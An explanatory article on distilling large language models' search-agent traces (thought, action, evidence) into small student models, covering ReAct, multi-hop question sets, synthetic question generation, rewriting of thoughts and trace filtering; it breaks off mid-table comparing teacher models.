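# Distilling a large model's search behaviour into smaller agents: how traces of thought, action and evidence are made and used, and how the training fails

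## What is a search trace, and why copy one from a larger model?

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers a question. It writes down what it needs to find out, sends a query to a search tool, reads the text that comes back, and repeats these steps until it can answer. Large models are good at this but expensive to run, so developers use distillation to pass the behaviour on to a smaller, cheaper model. They run a large model, the teacher, on hundreds or thousands of questions and record each attempt in full as a trace (many papers say "trajectory"). They then train a small model, the student, to write what the teacher wrote.

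A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine those probabilities, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The students in this field mostly have between half a billion and 13 billion parameters, and some teachers have hundreds of billions. Training sets the parameters using an enormous amount of text, and the model can then reproduce many facts from that text without looking them up, which is called parametric knowledge. Small models have less of this knowledge than large ones, and no model has facts newer than its training text.

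A search tool, such as a web search engine or a program that picks passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia, takes a query and returns text. The model writes a query in an agreed format, the software around it runs the search and pastes in the result, and the model continues from there. In retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler arrangement, a fixed procedure fetches some passages and the model answers from them in one go. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "agentic search", where the workflow is flexible and many steps long, and each query can depend on the results of the previous one.

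### The loop of thought, action and evidence

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the format that many later search agents adopted. OpenAI's WebGPT had browsed the web in 2021, but without writing out its reasoning. Other models wrote out their reasoning step by step, a practice called chain of thought, but had no way to check facts. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. The model writes a thought, which is free text about what to do next, and then an action, which is a command to a tool. The tool returns evidence, which the model reads before writing its next thought. A thought's only effect is to add to the text that the model reads when it writes the next step.

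The original tool was deliberately crude, with only three actions. One opened the Wikipedia page on a named subject and returned its first five sentences, or a list of similar titles if there was no such page. Another found the next sentence on the page containing a given phrase, like the find command in a browser. The third ended the attempt with an answer. For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues put six handwritten traces into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and the model continued in the same style without further training.

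Here is a complete trace for the question "In which town did the designer of the Marrick Point lighthouse grow up?" The question, the people and the places are all invented.

| Step | Thought | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question does not name the designer. Find the designer first. | Search: Marrick Point lighthouse designer | "Marrick Point lighthouse opened in 1874. The engineer Ada Thornbury designed it." |
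| 2 | The designer is Ada Thornbury. Next, find where she grew up. | Search: Ada Thornbury engineer childhood | "Ada Thornbury (1831–1902) was a civil engineer. She grew up in Port Ellery, where her father piloted ships." |
| 3 | The second result gives the town. | Answer: Port Ellery | (none) |

In symbols, a trace is a question followed by triples and a final answer:

τ = (x, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ), y)

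Here x is the question, each r is a thought, each a is an action, each o is the evidence the action returned, and y is the final answer and any thought that leads into it. The lighthouse trace has n = 2 because the agent searched twice. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same letters for the triples, with o standing for "observation", the more common word for evidence in this literature. The model writes every r, every a and y, but none of the o's. When it writes step i, its context contains x and all the earlier triples, so a poor query in step 1 leaves poor evidence there for the rest of the attempt.

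### Question sets and scores

The lighthouse question takes two steps because the second search needs the result of the first. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, and they call the linking item, here Ada Thornbury, the bridge entity. That 
term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to identify Thom Yorke first. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, which paid workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some of the questions compare two things instead of chaining them. Most work on distilling search has used HotpotQA for training.

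2WikiMultiHopQA is larger and was built more mechanically. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made its 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and its sister database, Wikidata. An example is which of two films has the older director.

Many HotpotQA questions can be answered without working through every step. In an example from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a model should first identify the author Kurt Vonnegut and then find his best-known satirical novel. It can skip the first step because only one person in the supplied paragraphs was known for a satirical novel. If a model gets each step right with probability p, working through k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. If it can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability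 r, that shortcut works equally well however long the chain is. With p = 0.8 and three steps, working through the chain succeeds at most about 51% of the time, so a shortcut that works 60% of the time is more likely to succeed. *MuSiQue* tries to keep r below pᵏ by joining single questions into about 25,000 chains of two to four steps, and discarding links where a trained model could still answer the later question with the earlier answer blanked out. The Vonnegut shortcut depends on having only a handful of paragraphs to choose from, so an agent that must find its own pages has less chance to use it.

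Two smaller sets serve only as tests. Bamboogle has 125 questions in the style of HotpotQA, written so that searching Google for the question does not directly produce the answer. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, is much harder. Its writers made each of the 1,266 questions by starting from a person, place or thing and choosing a set of properties that together fit nothing else (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*). One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with an actor born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. The answers are short and easy to check, but the writers made sure that another person could not find them within ten minutes.

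Researchers score the answers in one of three ways. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced an earlier reading test, gives the standard definitions of the first two, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If a student answers "the town of Port Ellery" where the reference is "Port Ellery", the exact match score is zero. For F1, two of the student's four words, not counting "the", are right (precision 0.5) and both reference words are present (recall 1), so the score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The third way is to have another language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference.

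An agent's score depends partly on how its answers are marked. In a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues found that 29% were correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reports exact match, *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports F1, and Kang and colleagues use a model as judge for their factual questions. Scores from these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

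### Why use a small model at all

Cost and speed are the obvious reasons to use a smaller model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) says that a typical agent sends its requests to one large general-purpose model in a central cloud, and argues that much of this work is simple enough for small models. A search agent calls its model at every step, and the text the model must process grows with each batch of evidence, so the price and the delay add up over a single question. Liu and colleagues say that models below 4 billion parameters are preferred in practice when the budget or the response time is tight.

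Training on traces can save money even when the model stays the same size. Chen and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when given example traces in its prompt and after being trained on traces. The trained version no longer needed the examples, and time per question fell from 9.0 seconds to 2.7. The cost per question fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 cents, because OpenAI charged eight times as much to use a trained model.

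Privacy is a third reason. A student small enough to run on its owner's machine can read confidential documents without sending them to an outside company. The protection is complete only if the search tool is local too, since a web search query still reveals what the user is looking for.

None of this shows that a small model can do the job. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for agents but reserves larger ones for the hardest cases, such as complex multi-hop reasoning, which is most of what a search agent does. The case for small search agents therefore needs the further argument that a model has less need to store facts if it can look them up.

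### Copying the search instead of the solution

Distillation is older than search agents. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the year Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge distillation", describes it as moving what a "cumbersome" model has learned into a "convenient" one. With language models, students first learned to copy worked solutions, in which the teacher writes out its reasoning. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, trained the model T5 XXL on solutions from PaLM and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 8.11% to 21.99%. In the same month, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, found that a student learned more from several different solutions to each problem than from one.

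Arithmetic suits this method because the problem contains everything the student needs, but the lighthouse question does not. A worked solution to it would read: "Ada Thornbury designed the lighthouse. She grew up in Port Ellery. The answer is Port Ellery." A student trained on that text may learn this one fact about Thornbury. For other questions, it learns to state a designer's name and home town without a source for either, so when it has no facts about the next lighthouse, it will produce names that merely sound right. The trace includes the same two facts as evidence. The parts the teacher wrote show how to find them, and the student can apply those steps to any other lighthouse.

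An intermediate approach gives the student the facts along with the solution. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2023) trained small models on worked solutions together with passages from an external store, and gave a theoretical analysis in which the store reduces how much a small model has to memorise. A student trained on search traces also learns to write its own queries.

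Yao and colleagues had already made the direct comparison in 2022. Without fine-tuning, their 540-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on HotpotQA with ReAct (27.4% exact match) than with chain of thought and no search (29.4%) or a bare answer (28.7%). A model that size could recall enough to answer without searching, at least on questions drawn from Wikipedia. When only prompted with examples, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions did worse with ReAct than with any of the other three methods tested. After fine-tuning on 3,000 traces that had ended in correct answers, they did best with ReAct. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on bare answers or worked solutions did much worse, and those models began to deteriorate soon after training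 started. *ReAct* gives the explanation above, that worked solutions teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while traces teach it to find them.

The contribution of the written thoughts is less certain. Removing them from the prompt lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA by only 1.7 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success in planning tasks, such as a text game about household chores, came from prompt examples that closely resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions. That study covered only prompting and planning, so it doesn't show what thoughts do for a student trained on search traces.

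Two papers from October 2023 established trace distillation as a method in its own right. Chen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 models on 500 successful HotpotQA traces from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. The 13-billion model reached 34.4%, ahead of prompted GPT-3.5 (31.4%) but well short of GPT-4 (42.0%). In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues aimed to train general agents. They collected 1,866 traces, mostly from GPT-4, across six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text game. They used these to train Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and held out HotpotQA as a test. In 2025, Kang and colleagues applied the method to smaller students, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a 32-billion-parameter teacher and tools for search and running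 code.

All of these students learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example texts, in this case the teacher's traces, to make their tokens more probable. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, for example by producing a correct answer. In on-policy distillation, which lies between the two, the student makes the attempts and the teacher scores each token.

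Liu and colleagues tested the central hope, that a small model can answer questions well if it is given the right text. They took 926 questions that a 32-billion-parameter teacher had answered correctly and gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence from the teacher's traces. It got 74.7% right, against 47.9% for a student of that size that did its own searching. The comparison somewhat favours the model given the evidence, because the teacher could already solve all 926 questions, and 47.9% is also the score they report for their distilled student on a separate set of 500 HotpotQA questions that were not filtered this way. Even so, the 27-point gap suggests that small models lose more accuracy in finding the evidence than in reasoning from it.

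## How does a teacher model produce the traces?

To produce traces, developers create questions that the teacher has to search to answer. They run the teacher on these questions, record each thought, action and piece of evidence, and convert the records into training text. Writing one trace by hand would take a person 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Search Agent SFT Data* (Nathawani, 2026), which describes how the chip company NVIDIA automated the work.

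### Making questions that need a search

Existing question sets are a poor source of long traces. HotpotQA questions usually take only two or three searches, and BrowseComp is small and would be useless as a test for any model trained on it. Developers therefore have language models write new questions around known facts, so that the answers are known in advance.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's software for this. The process starts from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as named links between entries. A program picks an entry at random and follows four to eight links. One path runs from NVIDIA to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then to Oregon State University, where he studied, to Benton County, where the university is, and to Thomas Hart Benton, the senator the county is named after. The last entry is normally the answer.

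A language model then turns the path into a question in two passes. The first draft spells out the links in order, which would tell an agent exactly what to search for. The second pass shortens the draft to a sentence or two and hides the names of the intermediate entries. Here the final question asks for the nickname of the 19th-century senator whose name is on the county containing the university where NVIDIA's chief executive took his bachelor's degree. (The model added the nickname, "Old Bullion", as an extra step.)

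Most of the paths never become traces:

| Stage | Number left | Main reasons for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through Wikidata | 50,000 | |
| Usable paths | 37,000 | The path makes no sense, or its last entry is too vague to be an answer |
| Usable questions | 24,000 | The question gives away the answer or an intermediate name, or the model finds no sensible question |
| Valid traces | about 7,000 | The teacher runs out of room or gives a wrong answer, or the question is faulty |

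The overall yield is about 14%. Random paths easily drift off topic. One of Nathawani's examples goes from "CEO" to "human being" to "civilization" to the Indus Valley. Filters remove entries that exist only for Wikidata's bookkeeping. They also remove answers such as "technology" or "people", which are so broad that almost any reply would be defensible.

The largest loss comes when the teacher, MiniMax-M2, tries to answer the questions by searching the live web. In a sample of 657 unfiltered traces, only 27.5% ended in the stored answer. Some of the misses were the teacher's errors, but others came from the questions, which can have several right answers or rely on outdated Wikidata entries. One question depended on who owns U.S. Steel. The stored answer was "United States", but the teacher answered "Japan" because Nippon Steel had bought the company. Another stored answer was "Portal:Arithmetic",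 the title of a Wikipedia index page that the filters had failed to remove.

It is unclear how many of the 7,000 traces are correct. Nathawani counts 6,974 runs that reached a final answer, which suggests that "valid" means finished. If so, and if the sample is typical, about 1,900 of them (27.5%) end in the stored answer. But 27.5% of the 24,000 questions is 6,600, so the 7,000 could instead be a count of correct traces. Nathawani's description of choosing the correct run with the fewest searches for each question supports this second reading.

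A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a good search. Nathawani shows a simplified record of a teacher answering an eight-link question that begins with the element lawrencium and ends with a system of astronomical coordinates. The teacher looks up where the physicist Ernest Lawrence studied and how long a semester lasts, then gives the right answer, although neither result mentions coordinates. The question describes the coordinate system, so the teacher may have already known the answer.

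In *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) made 100,000 questions in two other ways. For 60,000 of them, a program followed links through sites such as GitHub and Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions about the pages it found. The other 40,000 began as easy questions. A model picked a name in each one, searched for facts about it and replaced the name with a description. In the lighthouse question, "Marrick Point lighthouse" might become "the lighthouse that replaced a beacon wrecked in a storm". The answer is still Port Ellery, but the agent has to identify the lighthouse first, and each further round of replacement adds another step.

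*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) makes questions harder by blurring the facts. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name is reduced to an initial. The questions also draw on networks of linked entries instead of single chains, so there is no obvious order in which to search. OpenAI's o4-mini, with browsing tools, answered 90.2% of WebDancer's questions but only 47.3% of these. Part of that drop arises because blurred clues can fit more than one answer, a flaw that Li and colleagues acknowledge. One of their two printed examples asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mistake.

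### Running the teacher and keeping the record

The teacher can search the live web or a stored collection of documents. Live search returns the kind of pages the student will encounter in use, but the results change from day to day and each query costs money. Without limits, some runs would never end, so NVIDIA's published settings cap tool calls at 15 or 25 and set a time limit of 300 seconds.

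Searching a stored collection of documents is cheaper than searching the live web and gives repeatable results, and it may be good enough for making traces. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Research Trajectories*, the OpenResearcher project made its traces without web access, by searching a fixed collection with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching keywords. Training on those traces was enough for Nemotron Nano 3, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, to beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of multi-step research.

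In both WebDancer and WebSailor, the teacher could open whole web pages as well as search. Because the pages are long, another model summarized each one for the teacher's stated goal. Some of the evidence in these traces was therefore written by a model, and an error in a summary enters the trace as if it had been on the page.

The conversion to training text is mostly formatting. Software puts markers around every thought, action and piece of evidence so that a loss mask can later separate them. Chat models take messages that alternate between a user and an assistant, so WebDancer formats the thoughts and actions as the assistant's messages and the evidence as the user's. NVIDIA also gives all search results the same layout and drops runs that broke off before an answer.

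### One teacher or a team

WebDancer uses a single model for each trace, and Wu, Li and colleagues tried two kinds of model. GPT-4o wrote short thoughts, averaging 510 tokens. QwQ-Plus, a reasoning model (one trained to think at length before it answers), wrote thoughts averaging 1,599 tokens. After filtering, 7,678 traces with short thoughts and 6,550 with long ones remained.

A single teacher is simple to run, but its long thoughts caused difficulties. QwQ-Plus had not been trained with its own earlier thoughts in its input, so at each step it received only the earlier actions and evidence. Wu, Li and colleagues then put all the thoughts back into the finished trace. A student therefore learns to write its fifth thought with the previous four in its input, although the teacher wrote the fifth without them.

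Training on long thoughts also helped some students much more than others. Each student had three attempts at 103 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that often require web research. A 7-billion-parameter student solved 34.0% of them in at least one attempt after training on short thoughts, and 35.9% after training on long ones, a gain of two questions. Its share of invalid runs rose from 0.65% to 21.4%, often because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A 32-billion-parameter student that was already a reasoning model improved from 44.7% to 58.3%, though its invalid runs also rose, from 1.0% to 13.3%.

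*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) divided the teacher's work among three agents, all running on Alibaba's model Qwen-Max with different instructions. A planner breaks the question into steps and proposes the first query. A rewriter turns each query into at least three variants and runs the search. An observer reads the results and either answers or proposes the next query. The software joins their output into one trace, so the student learns to do all three jobs. This produced 58,000 traces with correct answers to HotpotQA questions.

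With a team of agents, each search takes at least two calls to the model, where a single agent needs one. This became a burden because Wu, Guan and colleagues also wanted 10 million traces for a preliminary exercise, in which the student searches for words blanked out of Wikipedia paragraphs. They therefore used the team only to start the collection, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the team's traces and had it produce more, retraining it as the collection grew. Larger students gained less from the extra traces than small ones did, and the paper suggests this is because the 7-billion-parameter model's traces lacked variety and difficulty.

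A team's instructions can also put bad habits into the traces. The observer is told to fill a gap from its own knowledge after at least two failed attempts to fix a search. In the merged trace, the student sees the failed attempts followed by a fact with no source. One of the worked examples in the same instructions also contradicts its evidence. According to the search results, the film director Ang Lee graduated from the National Taiwan College of Arts, but the next thought gives him a French literature degree from National Taiwan University. The final answer names the right college, so checking only the answer would not catch the error.

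Neither paper compares a teacher working alone to the same model working as a team, so it is not known whether the extra calls produce better traces.

### Replacing the teacher's thoughts

WebSailor keeps what the teacher did and throws away what it thought. A strong open reasoning model, such as QwQ-32B, first solves the question in the usual way. Li and colleagues then delete its thoughts, leaving the sequence of actions and evidence, and ask a second model to write a short reason for each action. In the notation used earlier, the new thought for step i is

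r̂ᵢ ~ π*( · | r̂₁, a₁, o₁, …, r̂ᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, oᵢ)

where π* is the second model and the hats mark rewritten thoughts. The second model works through the trace in order, reading its own earlier reasons as it goes. At step i it also sees the action aᵢ that it has to explain and the evidence oᵢ that the action returned.

Li and colleagues give two motives. First, reasoning models have strong verbal habits, and a student that copies them may be less able to develop its own ways of exploring. Second, long thoughts take up space. QwQ-Plus's thoughts in WebDancer average about 1,600 tokens, and twenty steps at that length would fill 32,000 tokens before counting any evidence. Li and colleagues discard traces longer than 32,000 tokens, and some of their questions take up to 40 tool calls.

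Saving context space is the better-supported reason for rewriting the thoughts. In WebDancer, some runs were invalid because students trained on long thoughts ran out of space. The evidence on style is mixed, because the student that was already a reasoning model did much better with the long thoughts. WebSailor did not train a student on the original thoughts for comparison, so its results don't show how much the rewriting helped.

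Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WebCoT*, rewrite thoughts for a different purpose: to add reflection and backtracking that the original traces lack. Their agent operates websites by clicking and typing. The same 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, produces the traces and later trains on them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o models supply most of the new reasoning. They use three methods:

- **Reflection and lookahead.** If the agent returned to a page it had already seen, the software cuts out the loop. A model then writes new thoughts for the remaining steps, explaining what each action should achieve and what comes next.
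- **Branching.** The agent proposes several actions, and a model predicts and scores their results. The comparison becomes the thought for the winning action.
- **Rollback.** The software takes a successful trace, inserts a different action and tries it on the real website. If that leads to failure, the trace gains a step back and a thought explaining why.

With all three additions, the trained model's score on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites, rose from 24.7% to 41.0%. The model reached 29.5% when trained on its own successful traces without the additions. The rewriting cost $27.67 in API charges.

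Not all of that gain comes from the new wording. Hu and colleagues also trained on the same actions with the original thoughts. For the traces with loops removed, the new thoughts made almost no difference on WebVoyager (31.8% against 31.4%), but they helped on a second web test, Mind2Web-Live (17.0% against 11.3%). When they added the branching traces, the new thoughts gave a higher score on WebVoyager (34.4% against 28.0%) but a lower one on Mind2Web-Live (15.1% against 20.8%).

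### Thoughts written after the action

In an ordinary trace, the teacher generates a thought and then an action conditioned on that thought. In WebSailor, the action comes first, and another model then generates a thought to justify it. This thought may not match the reasoning that produced the action.

Suppose the teacher had skipped the first lighthouse search and searched for "Ada Thornbury engineer childhood" because it remembered who designed the lighthouse. A second model, asked to explain that search, might write, "Thornbury built many lighthouses on this coast, so she is a likely candidate." The reason is plausible, but the teacher never used it. A student that copies it learns to name a likely engineer before finding any evidence.

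The second model is also given the search result, Port Ellery, so it might write, "Thornbury probably grew up in a port, so search for her childhood." When the student reaches that point in a new question, it doesn't have the result yet, so it may copy the confident tone but has to make up the content.

WebCoT offers some evidence that this happens. The model that writes the lookahead thoughts is given the rest of the trace, including later pages, but is instructed to write as though the action had not happened yet. Hu and colleagues normally rewrite only the traces that had loops. When they rewrote every trace, the WebVoyager score fell from 31.8% to 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.7%. The trained agent also described things that were not there. It reported a price of $799 that an Apple page did not show, and on another site it tried to click element 11 on a page with only five. Hu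 and colleagues treat this as a reason to rewrite sparingly. The writing model's access to later pages is a likely cause, though the experiment did not isolate it.

The three WebCoT methods differ in this respect. A branching thought records a comparison that was actually made before the action, so it is closer to a true account of the choice. A rollback thought is written by a model that has already been told the previous action was a mistake, whereas the student will have to notice the mistake itself.

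A student trained on WebSailor's traces can pick up the backward style too. In one sample run, the student was given a BrowseComp question about a software developer's first computer. Its last thought before answering starts with the answer, an Atari 130XE, and then recounts in the past tense how the agent found it, so the thought reads as an explanation of a finished search.

Rewritten thoughts can still be useful for training. A reason can lead a student to a good search even if it wasn't the teacher's reason, and WebSailor's students did better on BrowseComp than earlier open agents, though they also had reinforcement learning. The invented reasons are a bigger problem for someone who reads the thoughts to find out why an agent acted as it did. Even original thoughts may be unreliable for that purpose, but a rewritten thought comes from a model that did not choose the action. Researchers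 could test each rewritten thought by giving it to the teacher, without the action or its result, and checking whether the teacher chooses the same action. Neither WebSailor nor WebCoT includes that test. Other methods alter the teacher's thoughts less. Kang and colleagues, for example, change only how the first thought begins.

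## Which traces, and which teachers, make the best students?

Most developers choose traces by outcome filtering, which means keeping those that end in the correct answer and deleting the rest. It is cheap, but it ignores how the teacher got there. Here is an invented trace for the lighthouse question that an outcome filter would keep:

| Step | Thought | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the designer first. | Search: Marrick Point lighthouse designer | "The engineer Ada Thornbury designed it." |
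| 2 | Find out who designed the lighthouse. | Search: who designed Marrick Point lighthouse | "The engineer Ada Thornbury designed it." |
| 3 | The designer is Ada Thornbury. Next, find where she grew up. | Search: Marrick Point lighthouse opening date | "Marrick Point lighthouse opened in 1874." |
| 4 | Thornbury probably came from a port, and Port Ellery is the nearest one. | Answer: Port Ellery | (none) |

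Step 2 repeats a search that had already worked. In step 3, the thought describes one search, but the action runs a different one. The answer in step 4 is a lucky guess, because none of the evidence mentions Thornbury's childhood. A student trained on this trace learns to do all three.

Lucky guesses make up more of the correct traces when the questions are hard. Suppose the teacher finds the answer by searching with probability s, and when it fails to, guesses correctly with probability g. The share of correct traces that are guesses is then

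(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

With g = 0.1, that is about 1% when s = 0.9, but 19% when s = 0.3.

Outcome filtering also removes most of the long searches. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected traces from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 74% of them ended in the correct answer. The correct traces averaged 20.5 tool calls and the incorrect ones 65.5, so deleting the incorrect traces removes about a quarter of the traces but more than half of the tool calls.

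### Filters that look beyond the answer

Developers can make some lucky answers less likely by screening questions before the teacher runs. *Iris* (2026), a report on two search agents from a group called AllSpark, describes keeping a question only if a reference model gets it wrong without tools and right when given the relevant facts. *SearchArt* (2026), from a Huawei team, gives each question to a baseline model several times without tools, and removes the question or lowers its priority if any answer is correct. A teacher that knows more than the screening model can still answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

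After outcome filtering, the AllSpark group looks for traces in which the teacher got stuck in a loop. It slides a window along the text, compresses the contents with zlib, a standard compression library, and divides the original length by the compressed length. This ratio is around two for ordinary English prose but can exceed twenty for a sentence repeated fifty times. If the ratio for any window reaches a set threshold, the group discards the whole trace. This works wherever the loop starts and however long the repeated passage is. Separate checks catch other faults, such as consecutive tool calls with identical arguments.

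*SearchArt* drops traces with fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, traces in which over 20% of the tool calls failed, and traces with repetitive reasoning or a reply in the wrong language. A language model then picks a few of the remaining traces for each question, favouring efficient searches, well-supported answers and a variety of approaches.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) runs five checks in order and discards a trace at the first failure. The first four look for empty or broken tool results, formatting errors, unsuitable length and wrong answers. In the fifth, a language model reviews the whole trace for faults such as invented search results, faulty logic and sticking to an assumption after the evidence has contradicted it. This review could catch the guess in the lighthouse trace, which the other four checks would miss. About 33,000 traces remained after filtering.

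Developers disagree about whether short traces are good. Zhou and colleagues discard those under 8,192 tokens, reasoning that the questions were probably too easy. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a team at the phone maker OPPO keeps only the shortest correct trace for each question, to teach efficiency. But that trace may be short because the teacher guessed. The AllSpark group applies the same rule at a later stage, when selecting from the student's own successful attempts, but it requires a minimum number of tool calls to exclude lucky answers.

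All these filters keep or delete whole traces. The AllSpark group also removes individual bad turns from the training signal. A language model first criticizes a sample of traces freely, and the group turns the recurring complaints into a marking guide. The model then labels every turn "keep" or "mask", given the question, the correct answer and the neighbouring turns. Typical faults are a redundant search, a call to a tool that does not exist, and a thought that does not fit the action. A masked turn stays in the trace, so the student reads it as context but does not learn to write it. Pruning, by contrast, deletes the turn. The group masks at most 10% of the turns in a trace, because a search that looks wasteful on its own may have been reasonable to try.

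On BrowseComp, the resulting smaller Iris model scores 82.2%, and training raised the score of SearchArt's 27-billion-parameter student from 61.0% to 70.1%. But both teams also used reinforcement learning, and none of the papers on these search agents compares students trained with and without the filters. Other choices can matter a great deal. The same Iris model scores 64.7% without a procedure that clears the agent's history when its context window is full.

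### What happens when researchers test a filter on its own

The clearest test comes from software repair, where an agent edits a program until it passes a set of tests. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 successful traces and 5,000 failed ones from a public collection. A language model acting as critic labelled steps as good, unnecessary or harmful, and the researchers masked the harmful ones. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter student on different selections:

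| Training traces | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed, no masking | 28.5% |
| Successful only | 30.9% |
| Successful and failed, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| Successful and failed, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Outcome filtering raised scores by 2.4 points here, even though it halved the training data. Keeping the failed traces and masking their harmful steps added another 1.3. That is a small gain, since two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues therefore did five more training runs using only failed traces. Students averaged 29.7% with masking and 28.5% without, so masking probably helps a little.

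More surprisingly, training on failed traces alone, with nothing masked, raised the student's score from 7.0% to 28.5%, only 2.4 points less than training on successful traces did. The critic marked just 7.1% of the steps in the failed traces as harmful, so most of what a teacher does before reaching a wrong answer is apparently still worth copying.

Masking steps in the successful traces as well made the student worse. The critic's mistakes are a likely reason. On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, it chose the right label 58.6% of the time. About 40% of the steps it called harmful were not, and it missed 72% of the harmful steps. This problem could also affect Iris, because the AllSpark group masks turns in correct traces too. Its 10% cap may not be much protection, since Slinko and colleagues' critic had marked only 4.1% of the steps in successful traces. The AllSpark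 judge has the correct answer, so it may be more accurate, but *Iris* gives no figures for its accuracy.

*ABSeeker* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents, using a sliding scale instead of a mask. The method keeps successful and failed traces and gives every step a score r. The step's tokens then count in training with weight

w(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − β)))

A step that scores β has a weight of one half. The weight approaches 1 for higher scores and 0 for lower ones, and α sets how sharply it changes. A critic's mistake therefore does less damage when the score is close to β, because the step still has some weight.

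Two other experiments compare judging traces by their outcome with judging them by the agent's behaviour. *ClawTrack* (2026) starts from about 20,000 traces of general tool use. One set of students trained on 5,000 random traces with correct outcomes, and another on the 5,000 traces with the highest scores for how the agent worked. The second set did better at all three sizes tested. The gains rose with student size, from 10 to 16 to 19, on a measure that counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. But the two selections may have contained different tasks, which could explain part of the gain.

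The results are more mixed in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), where the agents train other language models. Filtering traces by behaviour alone gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for filtering by outcome alone, but outcome filtering produced improvements in 8 of the 12 settings, against 7 for behaviour filtering. Agents trained on the behaviour-filtered traces had at least one successful training run in every setting, while those trained on the outcome-filtered traces did so in 10. Behaviour filtering seems to have made the agents more reliable, but not better in every setting.

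These experiments suggest that a trace's steps are worth checking as well as its answer. However, none of them involved search. A bad step is often easier to recognize in software repair, where an edit can visibly break the program, than in search, where a sensible step may still find nothing.

### Does a stronger teacher teach better?

Developers commonly assume that the best teacher is the strongest model available. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested this on command-line work, in which an agent types commands to inspect files, edit them and run programs. They built the tasks from questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. They then took 8,100 successful traces from each of four teachers, all on the same tasks, and trained students with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The scores are for Terminal-Bench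 2.0, a separate test of command-line tasks:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per trace | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |

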